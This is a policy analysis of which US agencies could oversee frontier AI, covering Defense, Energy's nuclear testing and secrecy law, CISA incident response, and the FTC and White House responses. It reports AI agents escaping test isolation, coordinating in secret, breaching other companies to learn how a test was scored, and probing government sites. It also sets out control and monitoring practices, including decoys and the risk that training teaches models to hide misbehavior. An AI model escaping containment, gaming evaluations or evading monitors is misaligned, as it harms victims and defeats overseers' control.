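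### Directing the military's own AI

National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, which Trump signed on 5 June 2026, has the Defense Department work more with AI companies but gives it no new power over them. The Congressional Research Service describes it as guidance for speeding up the use of AI in national security. The memorandum directs agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models "broadly available to national security professionals", and requires the models they adopt to be reliable, steerable and controllable.

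The memorandum also directs the Defense and Energy secretaries, the Director of National Intelligence and the NSA's director to help companies protect their data centers and AI technology, which could include joint testing and technical support. After an incident, this would give military specialists a reason to be in contact with a developer. They might also enter its buildings, but only if the developer agreed.

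The department's main AI office is the Super Intelligence Office, which was called the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office until 13 November 2026. ExecutiveGov's *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office* reports that its programs and contracts continue unchanged. The office runs GenAI.mil and supports the Maven Smart System, which analyzes battlefield data. Its head, Cameron Stanley, led the project behind Maven and later worked at Amazon Web Services. He reports to Emil Michael, who wrote the memo against Anthropic and sits on the White House's Super Intelligence Force.

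The office's total budget and current headcount are hard to establish. In July the department awarded an $821 million order for work on one of the data platforms the office supports, which is 82 times what Commerce's AI testing center gets in a year. The department had asked for $13.4 billion for autonomy and AI in fiscal year 2026, but most of that was for systems such as drones and ground vehicles. Only $200 million was specifically for AI and automation, according to MeriTalk's *DoD Moves CDAO Under Research, Engineering Arm*. The same report describes a wave of departures among the office's leaders and technical staff during 2025, so staffing may limit the office more than funding does.

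### The case for military control, and the case against

The Defense Department could afford to oversee frontier AI. The House's defense spending bill for fiscal year 2027 totals $1.07 trillion. Commerce's center might need $60 million a year to test every major release, which is about 0.006 percent of that amount. The department also has secure networks, staff with security clearances, and experience testing models before it uses them.

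The department can also act quickly. Hegseth went from an ultimatum to a formal designation in a week, partly by skipping steps. The department conceded in court that it had made procedural errors under section 3252, which requires the Secretary to consult officials and to find that no less intrusive measure would work. The D.C. Circuit has since accepted that under the other statute the Secretary can ban a supplier before hearing its objections, at least when the need is urgent, so the next Secretary to do this would have a stronger legal position.

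The America First Policy Institute, a pro-Trump think tank, also makes a democratic argument in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*. It argues that decisions about war belong to officials who answer to the president and the public, and that a supplier that can withhold or alter a critical technology creates a risk even if it means no harm. This is a serious argument about how the military should use AI, but a much weaker one for military control over a model that schools and hospitals use, where mostly civilian officials should be accountable.

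The main objection to military oversight is that the Defense Department's interests could conflict with safety. A safety regulator will sometimes need a developer to add restrictions to a model, but the department's biggest fight with an AI company was about removing them. In his January memo on AI, Hegseth promised to replace "Utopian Idealism" with "Hard-Nosed Realism", and Stanley describes his office's mission as "decisive military superiority". Like the NSA, the department would want to use the models it assessed, so officials would be under pressure to keep a dangerous model running if it was the best at planning operations.

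Companies would also respond to that pressure. Anthropic has warned the D.C. Circuit that the ruling leaves American firms open to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). Anthropic has an interest in making that argument, but a developer that had just found a serious flaw in its model would still hesitate to tell an overseer that might treat the fix as manipulation.

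The department could reduce the conflict of interest by giving safety oversight to officials who don't also buy and promote AI. Michael currently supervises the office that spreads AI through the military, and he also judged whether a reluctant supplier was a threat.

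## What would the Energy Department and its national laboratories bring?

The Energy Department is a civilian agency that designs and builds the country's nuclear weapons, so it could bring some of the military's technical expertise to AI oversight without putting the military in charge. It has supercomputers, scientists with security clearances, and decades of experience guarding dangerous knowledge. It has also tested commercial AI models for nuclear risk in a top secret setting. But its strongest legal powers cover only nuclear information, so it would need a new law to run the advanced AI testing program that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal have proposed.

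### Laboratories, computers and money

The department has 17 national laboratories, and contractors run 16 of them. For example, a company formed by the University of California, Bechtel and others manages Lawrence Livermore, a nuclear weapons design laboratory in California. Most laboratory staff are not civil servants, so a laboratory can usually pay a specialist more than a federal office can. But a contractor can't order an AI company to do anything, so a federal official would have to sign any order based on a laboratory's findings.

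*The Genesis Mission* (Jamison, 2026) puts the department's scientific and technical workforce at about 40,000, including some specialists from private companies. Most work on subjects such as particle physics, batteries and weapons, and it is unclear how many could test a frontier model. If one in a thousand could, the department would have 40 testers, more than the roughly 33 people that the entire budget of Commerce's testing center might pay for.

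Congress has recently given the Energy Department roughly $50 billion a year. About half goes to the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), its agency that maintains the US nuclear stockpile and works to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. Testing every major AI release might cost $60 million a year, or about 0.12 percent of the department's budget.

In November 2025, the department had the world's three fastest supercomputers, according to the TOP500 ranking. The fastest, El Capitan at Lawrence Livermore, performs about 1.8 billion billion calculations a second. Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee is also adding two systems for AI research, Discovery and Lux, according to Jamison. The ranking measures speed at the high-precision arithmetic that physics simulations need, so it is a poor guide to how these machines compare with an AI company's. The largest AI companies have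 much more computing power for training models, but testing a finished model only requires running it, which takes far less.

The department's scarcest asset is people who can tell whether a model's answers about nuclear weapons are right. A model might confidently explain how to shape the explosives in a bomb, and most testers couldn't say whether the design would work. A weapons designer could, but that judgment would be secret.

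### What the nuclear tests found

In April 2024, NNSA experts began trying to get Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet to reveal information that could help someone build a weapon, and they later did the same with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic believed the tests were the first use of a frontier model in a top secret environment, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024). Firstpost, an Indian news site, reported in November 2024 that Anthropic had not disclosed any findings. Both models are now far behind the frontier, so even the unpublished results would be of little use for judging today's risks.

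The public result of this work is a classifier that looks for dangerous conversations about nuclear weapons. Anthropic describes how the two sides built it without sharing what each had to protect:

1. The NNSA wrote a list of warning signs that it could legally show to Anthropic's staff.
2. Anthropic used the list to build the classifier.
3. The company generated artificial conversations, some harmful and some harmless, so it didn't have to hand over its users' chats.
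4. The NNSA checked whether the classifier had labeled them correctly, and Anthropic refined it.

In a preliminary test, the classifier labeled 96.2 percent of conversations correctly. It caught 94.8 percent of the harmful ones and raised no false alarms.

These figures are good, but the test was small. All of the errors were misses, so if *h* is the share of conversations that were harmful, 0.052*h* = 0.038 and *h* is about 0.73. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* reported that the company used more than 300 artificial prompts. With 300, only about 80 would have been harmless. A classifier that wrongly flags nearly 4 percent of harmless conversations would have about a one in twenty chance of classifying all 80 correctly.

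The classifier raised false alarms when Anthropic used it on real conversations. It flagged some people who were only discussing news from the Middle East. A second system identified these conversations as harmless by reviewing flagged conversations in groups. The classifier also caught Anthropic's own testers, who didn't know it was running. All of this comes from Anthropic, and the NNSA has not published a separate evaluation.

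The same method could work for other dangers where the government has the secret information and a company has the users. However, Anthropic took part voluntarily, and the NNSA had no general power to make other developers participate.

The department also depended on Commerce for access to companies' models. The Department of Energy's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2024) with NIST gave the department the lead on nuclear and radiological tests, both classified and unclassified. The department would also test for chemical and biological threats. Commerce led unclassified tests of other risks, such as cyberattacks and loss of control, and led negotiations with companies for access on behalf of both departments.

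The agreement was due to last until August 2029, but it is not legally binding, it provides no money or staff, and either side can leave with 30 days' notice. Energy Department specialists can still join tests through the interagency task force that Commerce's center runs, so some of the cooperation has survived the change of administration.

The White House has mostly relied on other agencies for help with AI-powered hacking. Executive Order 14409 gave the Energy Department no named role in building the NSA's cyber test or setting its threshold. The Energy Department also did not join NIST, the NSA and CISA in issuing voluntary practices in October 2026 for handling AI agents that evade their controls during training, according to Executive Gov.

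### The Genesis Mission

Most of the department's AI work involves using the technology. In November 2025 Trump launched the Genesis Mission, which aims to double the productivity of American science within a decade. Darío Gil, the department's under secretary for science, leads it. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) reports 297 projects in the mission's first year.

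The Genesis Mission's central product is a shared platform that gives researchers access to AI models, scientific data and computing power through a single login. After several delays, the department showed it in a prerecorded video in July 2026. FedScoop's *Energy Department demos Genesis Mission platform* reported $293 million for the research teams, including $60 million over three years for the largest project, which is on nuclear energy.

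Some of this experience would help a regulator. Gil said in FedScoop's *Energy Department to present early iteration of Genesis Mission platform this year* that his teams use AI to attack and defend the platform, then improve its defenses. Staff who do this regularly would be better prepared to investigate an AI agent that had broken out of a test. But the department built and controls its platform, whereas a regulator would need access to a company's systems.

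The agreement that NIST signed with the department's Office of Science in August 2026 adds little to the case for the department as a regulator. NIST announced it as part of the Genesis Mission, with early projects on using AI to make drones and defend infrastructure from cyberattacks. The announcement does not mention testing frontier models for danger. A different part of the department tested Claude for nuclear risk.

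Genesis has also given the department a stake in the AI industry. *DOE Seeks Input for Genesis Mission Initiative to Build Open-Weight AI Models* (Bennet, 2026) reports that the department is developing its own open-weight model, Genesis-Science-1, with the AI company Arcee. Its partners include Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, according to *Trump Energy Official Believes Genesis Mission Will Unlock Rapid Scientific Discovery* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026). If the department suspended a partner's best model, its own researchers might be unable to keep working.

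Funding is already a sensitive subject. In November, Gil disputed reports that his office was diverting research funds to Genesis (Zhang 2026, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*). Scientists in other fields would probably make the same complaint about a new AI testing program that lacked its own funding.

### How information can be secret from its creation

Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, a category of information called restricted data is secret from the moment somebody creates it until the government declassifies it, even if its creator has never seen a government document. Most other government secrets become secret only when an official decides to classify them. Restricted data covers the design, manufacture and use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material such as plutonium, and the use of that material to produce energy (Department of Energy's *Restricted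 Data*).

Under the U.S. Code, a person who discloses restricted data intending to injure the United States or help a foreign nation can go to prison for life. The maximum is ten years if the person only had "reason to believe" that someone would use the data for either purpose. The Attorney General can also ask a court to stop a disclosure before it happens.

The government used that last power in 1979 against *The Progressive*, a magazine that planned to explain how a hydrogen bomb works. The writer, Howard Morland, had relied on interviews and public information, but the government argued that the danger lay in "certain concepts never heretofore disclosed in conjunction with one another". A judge temporarily blocked the article. The government dropped the case later that year, after a newspaper published similar information, so no appeals court decided whether the rule was constitutional.

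The government has rarely applied the rule to technology that private companies developed. Secrecy News, a newsletter from the Federation of American Scientists, describes one example, SILEX, a method of enriching uranium with lasers. An Energy Department official recalled at least one other case, which involved similar technology.

The Act also has a check on overclassification. The department must continually review which restricted data it can safely release. It decides jointly with the Defense Department on data mainly about the military use of weapons, and the president settles any disagreement about publishing that data. An AI law could copy this arrangement so that an agency keeping a test result secret doesn't decide alone how long to do so.

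### Could the rule reach an AI model today?

Zhang and Henderson argue in *AI “Born Secret”?* that a model could produce restricted data even if its training data contained no secrets. A model can combine public facts into a result that nobody has published, much as Morland did, and that result may be restricted data if it is a workable bomb design. They also argue that the weights of an open model might be restricted data if anyone could extract such a design from them. A company that runs its model on its own servers is in a better position because it can filter the answers.

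| Example | Does the rule apply? | What could the government do under the Act? |
|---|---|---|
| A chatbot gives a user a bomb design that is still secret | Probably, to the answer | Ask a court to stop further disclosures |
| A company plans to publish the weights of a model that can produce that design | Possibly, to the weights | Ask a court to block publication |
| A chatbot explains a reactor using declassified textbooks | No | Nothing |
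| A model helps someone design a dangerous virus | No | Nothing |
| An AI agent escapes a test and attacks a hospital's computers | No | Nothing |

Zhang and Henderson add that the Energy Secretary could subpoena a developer suspected of disclosing nuclear secrets. This power would be limited to that subject.

The developer's state of mind would be the hardest thing to prove. The statute requires reason to believe that somebody *will* use the data to injure the country or help a foreign one, and a company with millions of students among its users could argue that it had no such belief. Zhang and Henderson reply that the judge in the *Progressive* case effectively inferred reason to believe from the danger of the information, and that AI companies have publicly warned about nuclear risks. Their argument is stronger against a company that ignores a specific warning from the NNSA than against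 one that makes a general statement about future models. Publishing careful warnings shouldn't make a company easier to prosecute than one that never looks for the danger.

A lesser offense covers federal contractors and licensees, which could include AI developers that work for the government. It applies when they knowingly disclose the data, even if they don't expect harm to result. The maximum fine is $12,500, which would hardly deter a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars.

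Almost everything else would require a new law. Mark and Scher (2025) conclude in *Governing AI R&D* that no agency has standing authority to classify AI research or to restrict frontier models in general. They rely on the major questions doctrine, under which courts expect Congress to clearly authorize an agency to use a power of great economic and political importance. They propose the Atomic Energy Act as a precedent for classifying dangerous AI research.

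The Act's secrecy rule would be difficult to copy. Mark and Scher expect the First Amendment to protect much AI research, so the government would have to show that publishing it posed a direct, immediate and irreparable threat. A complete hydrogen bomb design might meet that test, but a method for training models more cheaply almost certainly wouldn't. Secrecy would also be harder to maintain. Someone who steals an AI method can try it on rented computers, whereas using a bomb design also requires plutonium or highly enriched uranium.

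The Act also required licenses for nuclear reactors, and this is probably the better precedent for AI. Mark and Scher think courts would accept a licensing system for releasing models if Congress clearly authorized it. They are more worried about speed. The White House can take 90 days to review a proposed rule, the public usually gets 30 to 60 days to comment, and a second review can take another 90. That is up to 240 days, not counting the time to write the rule. A company that releases four major models a year would release two or three in that time. Mark and Scher recommend that Congress exempt an AI regulator from some of these steps, although the steps also protect companies from badly written rules.

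### Why Congress broke up the Atomic Energy Commission

In 1946 Congress transferred control of atomic energy from the Army to a five-member civilian Atomic Energy Commission (Quist, 2002, *Security Classification of Information*). The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 let private companies own reactors, which gave the commission the conflicting jobs of promoting and regulating the industry.

In 1961 the commission tried to solve the conflict internally by separating its regulatory staff from the managers who developed reactors, but both groups still answered to the same five commissioners. The development side also controlled much of the money for safety research, and favored work on a new type of reactor over questions about the plants companies were already building.

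The consequences became public in 1972, when the commission held long hearings on whether emergency cooling systems would prevent a meltdown. Experts from its own laboratory at Oak Ridge doubted some of the assumptions behind the commission's rules. The commission had people qualified to see the problem, but it had not given them enough money or influence.

Congress broke up the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974, partly because it both promoted and regulated nuclear power, and partly because the 1973 oil crisis had created demand for one agency to develop all kinds of energy. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission took over licensing. The laboratories and the weapons work went to a new energy research agency, which became part of the Energy Department in 1977. Making the department the licensing authority for AI would therefore give the successor to the commission's promotional side the kind of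 job that Congress took away from it in 1974.

The comparison is imperfect because the old commission had spent years trying to create a nuclear industry, whereas the AI industry would exist without Genesis. But the department is building its own model and relies on other developers for its main science program. If it restricted open-weight models, for example, it would have to apply the restriction to Genesis-Science-1 or explain the exception.

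The government hasn't always kept the promotion and regulation of nuclear power apart since 1974. In May 2025 Trump ordered the Energy Department to approve some pilot reactors itself, without a license from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The objection to one agency doing both jobs probably wouldn't stop a president who wanted the department to oversee AI.

### Testing in one place and licensing in another

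The objection is much weaker if the laboratories only test models and another agency decides what to do about the results. Nuclear regulation already works partly this way. The 1974 law required federal agencies to provide research services to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission on request and for payment, and the commission still hires the national laboratories.

A licensing agency could ask Lawrence Livermore whether a new AI model would help someone build a weapon. The laboratory would test the model on a classified network and report what it found. The agency would then approve the release, require a fix or refuse, and the company could appeal. Gil's office would have no say in the decision, even if it wanted to use the model for Genesis.

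The laboratories would still get most of their money from the department, so their managers might worry about upsetting it. The Atomic Energy Commission's experience suggests that the licensing agency should control the testing budget and choose the laboratory. The agency should also avoid teams that work with the same developer on Genesis. These rules would leave fewer qualified testers, and passing secret results between agencies would take time, but neither problem seems serious enough to justify putting both jobs in one department.

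The 2024 agreement between the two departments already divides some of the work this way. Congress could build on it by giving Commerce's center, or a new agency, the power to demand a model and delay its release.

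## What could the Department of Homeland Security do in an AI emergency?

The Department of Homeland Security could help the victims of an AI-driven cyberattack within hours, but it couldn't order the AI's developer to stop the attack. Its cyber agency, CISA, can give binding orders only to civilian federal agencies, and its work with hospitals, banks and AI companies is mostly voluntary. A 2022 law will eventually require many companies to report serious cyber incidents to CISA. But the company that suffers the attack is the one that must report it, so the developer of an escaped AI agent might not have to.

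### Orders for agencies, requests for companies

CISA's strongest tool is the binding operational directive, which requires civilian federal agencies to take specific steps to protect their computers. If an AI model found a serious flaw in common email software, CISA could order the Agriculture Department, but not a supermarket chain, to fix it within days. A directive could also affect an AI developer indirectly. For example, CISA could order agencies to disconnect a model that was attacking their networks, but the developer could keep running it for everyone else.

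Private organizations choose whether to work with CISA. *CISA Rolls Out Red Team Advisory to Sharpen Cyber Defense Practices* (Bennet, 2026) describes simulated attacks on two infrastructure organizations that had asked for them. At the first, CISA's testers broke into several workstations and moved on to other systems without the security staff noticing. The second organization caught the first attempt, so the testers had to continue as if they had already broken in. An AI agent could exploit the same weaknesses, but CISA can't test an organization this way without its consent.

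CISA also has some experience with AI companies. According to its press release, it has published a playbook on how developers can voluntarily share information about incidents. SecurityWeek reported that more than 50 AI experts from government and industry met for an exercise at a Microsoft facility in Virginia. The exercise mainly covered incidents that endanger an AI system or the systems that depend on it. An agent that attacks somebody else's network is a different problem, because the company that has to stop the agent is not the victim.

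### Would an AI developer have to report?

The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act became law in March 2022, but its reporting duties start only when CISA's final rule takes effect. Companies would then have 72 hours to report a substantial cyber incident and 24 hours to report a ransom payment. CISA proposed a rule in April 2024 but missed the legal deadline of October 2025 for the final rule, according to Hunton's *CISA Plans to Finalize Cyber Incident Reporting Regulations in September 2026* (2026). It then missed its own targets of May and September 2026.

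CISA sent its final rule on cyber incident reporting to the White House for review on 1 October, and it was still there on 11 November, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form* (2026). The rule is expected to take effect in early 2027, according to National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026). Until then, only federal civilian agencies have to report incidents to CISA.

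The proposal covers companies too large to count as small businesses in 16 sectors, and some organizations, such as certain hospitals, regardless of size. Information technology is one of the sectors, so OpenAI and Anthropic would probably be covered. But Mondaq's *Looming Incident Reporting Mandates* points out that CISA took its sector descriptions from older plans, many from 2015, that were not written for regulation. Industry and some in Congress have complained that the proposal is too broad, so the final version could cover fewer organizations.

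Even a covered developer would have to report only incidents that it *experiences* and that actually endanger an information system, or the information on it, "without lawful authority". For example, Anthropic would have to report the theft of its model weights. But if one of its agents broke into a hospital, the hospital would have to report the incident, while Anthropic might not have to.

CISA could argue that an agent that breaks through its developer's own security has endangered the developer's systems too. The developer could reply that the agent had permission to run on those systems and did no serious damage until it left. CISA's argument seems stronger if the agent steals passwords or disables monitoring on its way out, and much weaker if it leaves through an internet connection that was accidentally left open.

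The rule would also let CISA subpoena companies, with the courts as a last resort, and the proposal would make companies keep incident records for two years, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *US: Critical Infrastructure Braces for New Cyber Reporting Rules* (2026). These powers would help CISA find out what happened, but they wouldn't allow it to shut down a model.

### What the June order asked for

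Executive Order 14409 gave CISA new duties but no power over AI companies. CISA was to help lead work on the NSA's cyber test and, within 30 days, issue directives and guidance on defending civilian agencies. The White House also told it to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate. A rural hospital could use such a model to find security weaknesses before an attacker did, but it would still need someone to fix them.

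The order also put the Treasury Department in charge of forming a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities, in consultation with CISA, the NSA and the National Cyber Director. AI models can find flaws much faster than people can fix them, and different models often find the same ones. The clearinghouse is supposed to prevent duplicate searches, check that reported flaws are real and decide which to fix first.

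The White House launched the clearinghouse on 14 July under the name Gold Eagle, twelve days after the order's deadline. A senior official said industry and government engineers would work together on the fixes (Gold, 2026, *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse*). The administration did not name the companies involved. SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) reported that the administration also had not said which agency would run Gold Eagle from day to day, and that the program coordinates repairs but doesn't order companies to make them.

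CISA and Treasury have since released a Gold Eagle software tool, which Executive Gov's *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting* (2026) describes. The tool checks incoming reports, removes duplicates, and passes the valid ones to the platform CISA already used for disclosing flaws. If three companies report the same flaw in a video player, for example, the player's maintainers should have to deal with only one case.

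The White House's launch statement for Gold Eagle promised repairs "at a speed and scale never seen before". In *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges*, Geller (2026) reports that experts considered the government's promises overblown but said Gold Eagle could help organizations decide what to fix first. Even after reports are sorted, the software's maintainers still have to write the repairs, and volunteers maintain much of the open-source software that companies rely on.

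### Ten practices for agents that break the rules

On 16 October, CISA, NIST and the NSA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), which sets out ten voluntary practices for companies that train or test highly capable AI agents. It defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's rules or security measures. A near-miss is an event that could foreseeably have become a control incident.

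An agent's action is "uninstructed" if neither the operator nor an attacker told the agent to take it. If a criminal hides instructions in a web page and an agent follows them, the agent's actions are instructed under the document's definition. An agent that makes unauthorized payments on its own would meet the definition of uninstructed, even if no computer system was damaged. The agencies also distinguish a control incident, where the AI is the source of the trouble, from an ordinary cyber incident, where a computer system is the target, though one event can be both.

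| Stage | Practices | Example of what a company should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Technical controls; 2. Staff readiness | Send an agent's internet traffic through a monitored gateway |
| Detect | 3. Monitoring; 4. Secure monitors | Plant decoys that reveal an agent outside its boundaries |
| Respond | 5. Evidence; 6. Shutdown | Save the model's weights and logs, and pause similar agents |
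| Recover | 7. Verified containment | Replay the incident to check that the new controls would have caught it |
| Report | 8. Affected parties; 9. Government; 10. The public | Give a victim's technicians a timeline of what the agent did |

If an incident happens during training, a careless correction in the recovery stage could teach the model to hide its behavior better, a problem that ordinary cybersecurity doesn't have. The practices therefore call for companies to recover in a way that doesn't make future misbehavior harder to detect.

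Under practices that CISA helped write, companies should first make any legally required reports to CISA and the police or FBI. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that they should then voluntarily tell Commerce's testing center and the NSA's AI center about control incidents and near-misses, including what the agent did without permission and why. The practices don't name CISA as a recipient of these AI-specific reports, so after a serious incident CISA might have the victim's account while Commerce and the NSA had the developer's.

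The same article predicts that the practices will become a benchmark for whether a company behaved reasonably. If they do, ignoring them could hurt a developer in a lawsuit, but only after the harm had occurred.

A co-founder of the security company Mitiga complained in TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* that the practices were written for AI developers and not for the organizations their agents attack. His company sells security services, but his concern about delay is valid. He wrote that OpenAI took 84 days to notify Australia of a breach involving one of its agents, so a hospital under attack can't count on the developer to alert it first.

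### An escaped agent in a hospital

Suppose a developer is testing an AI agent at night. The agent finds a security flaw in the test environment, reaches the internet and breaks into the network of a private hospital in Kansas. It takes over some of the hospital's computers to continue its task, and the hospital's laboratory system stops working.

| Hours after escape | What happens | What CISA can do | Where it needs someone else |
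|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The agent enters the hospital's network | Nothing, because nobody has told it | The developer could shut the agent down if its monitors worked |
| 2 | The hospital realizes that it is under attack | Nothing yet | The hospital decides whether to send ambulances elsewhere |
| 4 | The hospital files a report | Ask for logs, offer help and warn other hospitals | The FBI can investigate a possible crime |
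| 8 | The logs point to the developer | Ask it to stop the agent and keep the evidence | The FBI would need a judge's warrant to search its servers |
| 12 | The agent reaches a civilian federal agency | Order civilian agencies to block it | The Defense Department and NSA handle military networks |
| 24 | The developer has stopped the agent and wants to resume testing | Ask it to wait | Commerce's center could check the fix if the developer agreed |
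| 74 | The hospital's report would be due under the pending rule | Demand information if the hospital hasn't reported | A court could enforce the demand |

CISA estimates that its online form takes 30 minutes to complete, according to Help Net Security's *CISA tweaks cyber incident form to spot attacks that might be linked* (2026). The hospital would probably report ordinary hacking, because it couldn't easily tell an AI agent from a person. The form, which CISA revised in November, asks organizations to describe attacks in standard terms. If a second hospital reported the same techniques an hour later, CISA would be more likely to notice the connection.

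The pending rule would give the hospital until hour 74 to report, but the agent could reach many other networks by then. An early voluntary report would therefore be much more useful than a required one three days later. According to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*, participants in a NIST workshop with more than 400 attendees warned that agent failures may unfold faster than people can respond.

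At hour 8 the developer would probably cooperate, since it wouldn't want patients to die or their families to sue. But it might stop only the escaped agent and insist that its other agents are safe, while CISA might want every agent that uses the same model paused for a week. CISA couldn't force the developer to pause them.

The FBI couldn't easily do so either. The June order directs the Attorney General to prioritize cases against anyone who "utilizes AI to illegally access or damage a computer". The FBI would have good reason to investigate at first, because nobody would know whether a person had directed the agent. But if the logs showed that the agent had acted on its own, prosecutors would struggle to prove that anyone at the company had used it to break in. They could ask a judge to halt the company's tests, but they would need to show that continuing them was likely to break a law.

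The Commerce and Defense departments also lack clear authority to stop a private test. A bill in Congress would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown.

If the hospital belonged to the Department of Veterans Affairs, a civilian federal agency, CISA could order the department to disconnect the affected systems or fix the flaw. The developer could still refuse CISA's requests.

### Experience and capacity

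Congress created the Department of Homeland Security after 9/11 to bring scattered agencies together, and responding to an AI attack on several hospitals would take that kind of coordination. CISA, the department's cybersecurity agency, already takes reports from victims and warns other likely targets. The NSA may understand the attack better, but a hospital administrator would probably find it easier to call a civilian agency. If the attack also cut off power or water, the department could bring in FEMA.

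But CISA has shrunk since 2025 and has struggled to keep up with its existing work. A lapse in the department's funding forced CISA to postpone public meetings on the reporting rule from the spring to June. The rule's delays are only partly due to CISA's weakness, because the agency also had many public comments to work through. The rule will add a lot of work. Frank Balonis, a security executive at the software company Kiteworks, estimates that it would cover 316,000 organizations. If one in a hundred had a reportable incident each year, CISA would receive about nine reports a day, and its analysts would have to spot the few that involved an escaped agent.

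The White House also doesn't seem to consider CISA a leader on AI. On 5 October, *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* (Geller, 2026) described CISA as "nowhere to be seen" in the government's newest AI security project. If officials leave CISA out of their planning, they may have to work out its role during an emergency.

More money and staff would make CISA better at helping victims, but it would still need a new law to control a developer. It would also need people who can judge whether a model is safe to restart, and Commerce's center is much better prepared to do that. Under current law, the most practical arrangement is for CISA to lead the work with victims while Commerce's center deals with the developer, as long as they agree beforehand to share reports immediately.

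## Where did authority move after the AI incidents of summer 2026?

In July 2026, AI agents escaped from a test at OpenAI and attacked another company. By November, the government had opened a Federal Trade Commission (FTC) inquiry, made a voluntary pact with six companies, and set up task forces at the White House and the Justice Department. None of these gave an agency new legal power over AI developers, but they moved more of the coordination to the White House and to Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, who can't order a developer to shut down a model.

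### What the government was reacting to

Between 11 and 13 July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, while OpenAI was testing how well they could hack. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. Four days later, OpenAI found that its agents were probably responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack, apparently to find out how the test was scored.

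On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organizations during misconfigured tests going back to April. One model had published a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). Anthropic disclosed another incident in September. Later that month OpenAI paused training of its latest models after reporting that its agents had probed US government websites. No agency appears to have ordered the pause.

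These incidents only partly test who would gain power after a disaster, because they caused no known deaths. Still, the government compelled surprisingly little. In June the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw two models because their safeguards could be bypassed. In July AI agents broke into a company, but no comparable order became public. One explanation is legal, since Commerce's export powers cover foreigners' access to a model and are poorly suited to a test that gets out of control. Another is that the administration was already in a dispute with Anthropic and was on better terms with OpenAI. The public evidence isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

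### The Federal Trade Commission's inquiry

The FTC enforces consumer protection and competition law. On 30 September an official confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers. Axios reported in *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety* (2026) that the inquiry began before OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack. That disclosure therefore can't have prompted the inquiry, though it may have given investigators more to ask about.

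The FTC already had legal powers that Commerce's testing center lacks, and the inquiry did not add to them. The FTC can demand documents, written answers and testimony from a company, and ask a court to enforce the demand. It can also sue over "unfair or deceptive" business practices.

Deception is easier to prove than unfairness. The FTC could sue a developer that told customers outside experts tested every model for dangerous behavior, but skipped the tests on one. A practice is unfair if it causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that the practice's benefits don't outweigh. Hospital patients couldn't avoid an attack by an escaped agent, but they may never have used the developer's products, so the company could argue that they weren't its consumers.

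The FTC can also ask a judge to halt a practice while a case continues. Of the four responses, this is probably the closest to a power to stop a dangerous test, but the judge would have to agree that the test probably broke the law.

FTC cases are also slow. In 2019 the agency settled a privacy case with Facebook for $5 billion, about 16 months after confirming its investigation. But the settlement changed how Facebook was governed, requiring an independent privacy committee on its board and an outside assessor. The administration asked AI companies for similar measures without a lawsuit.

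### The White House Accord

On 29 September Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI, signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The law firm Crowell & Moring describes its four layers in *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026):

- Internal controls monitor models during training and use, and keep them from gaining unintended access to computer systems.
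- An internal team checks that the controls work and fixes any problems.
- An independent outside auditor checks them as well.
- An independent committee of the company's board oversees this work and receives the reports.

Large companies check their accounts in much the same way, but Congress made many of those checks compulsory in 2002, after the accounting scandal at the energy company Enron, and created a board to inspect the auditors. The Accord has no such inspector. Each developer chooses its own auditor, and the last of the four layers is the developer's board, so an auditor who finds something alarming might never tell the government.

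Trump called the Accord "morally binding", according to Yeni Şafak's *White House forms task force to assess AI risks*. The Accord suggests only that it may make sense "over time" to turn its steps into law. Meta did join the Accord, though it had no announced testing agreement with the Commerce Department.

The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. Crowell & Moring warns that this could raise antitrust concerns, and private plaintiffs have already sued over alleged coordination to slow AI development. If the six companies agreed to delay any model that failed a shared safety test, a customer could argue that they had conspired to withhold better products. The Accord doesn't protect them from such a claim, and the government that asked them to cooperate also enforces the antitrust laws.

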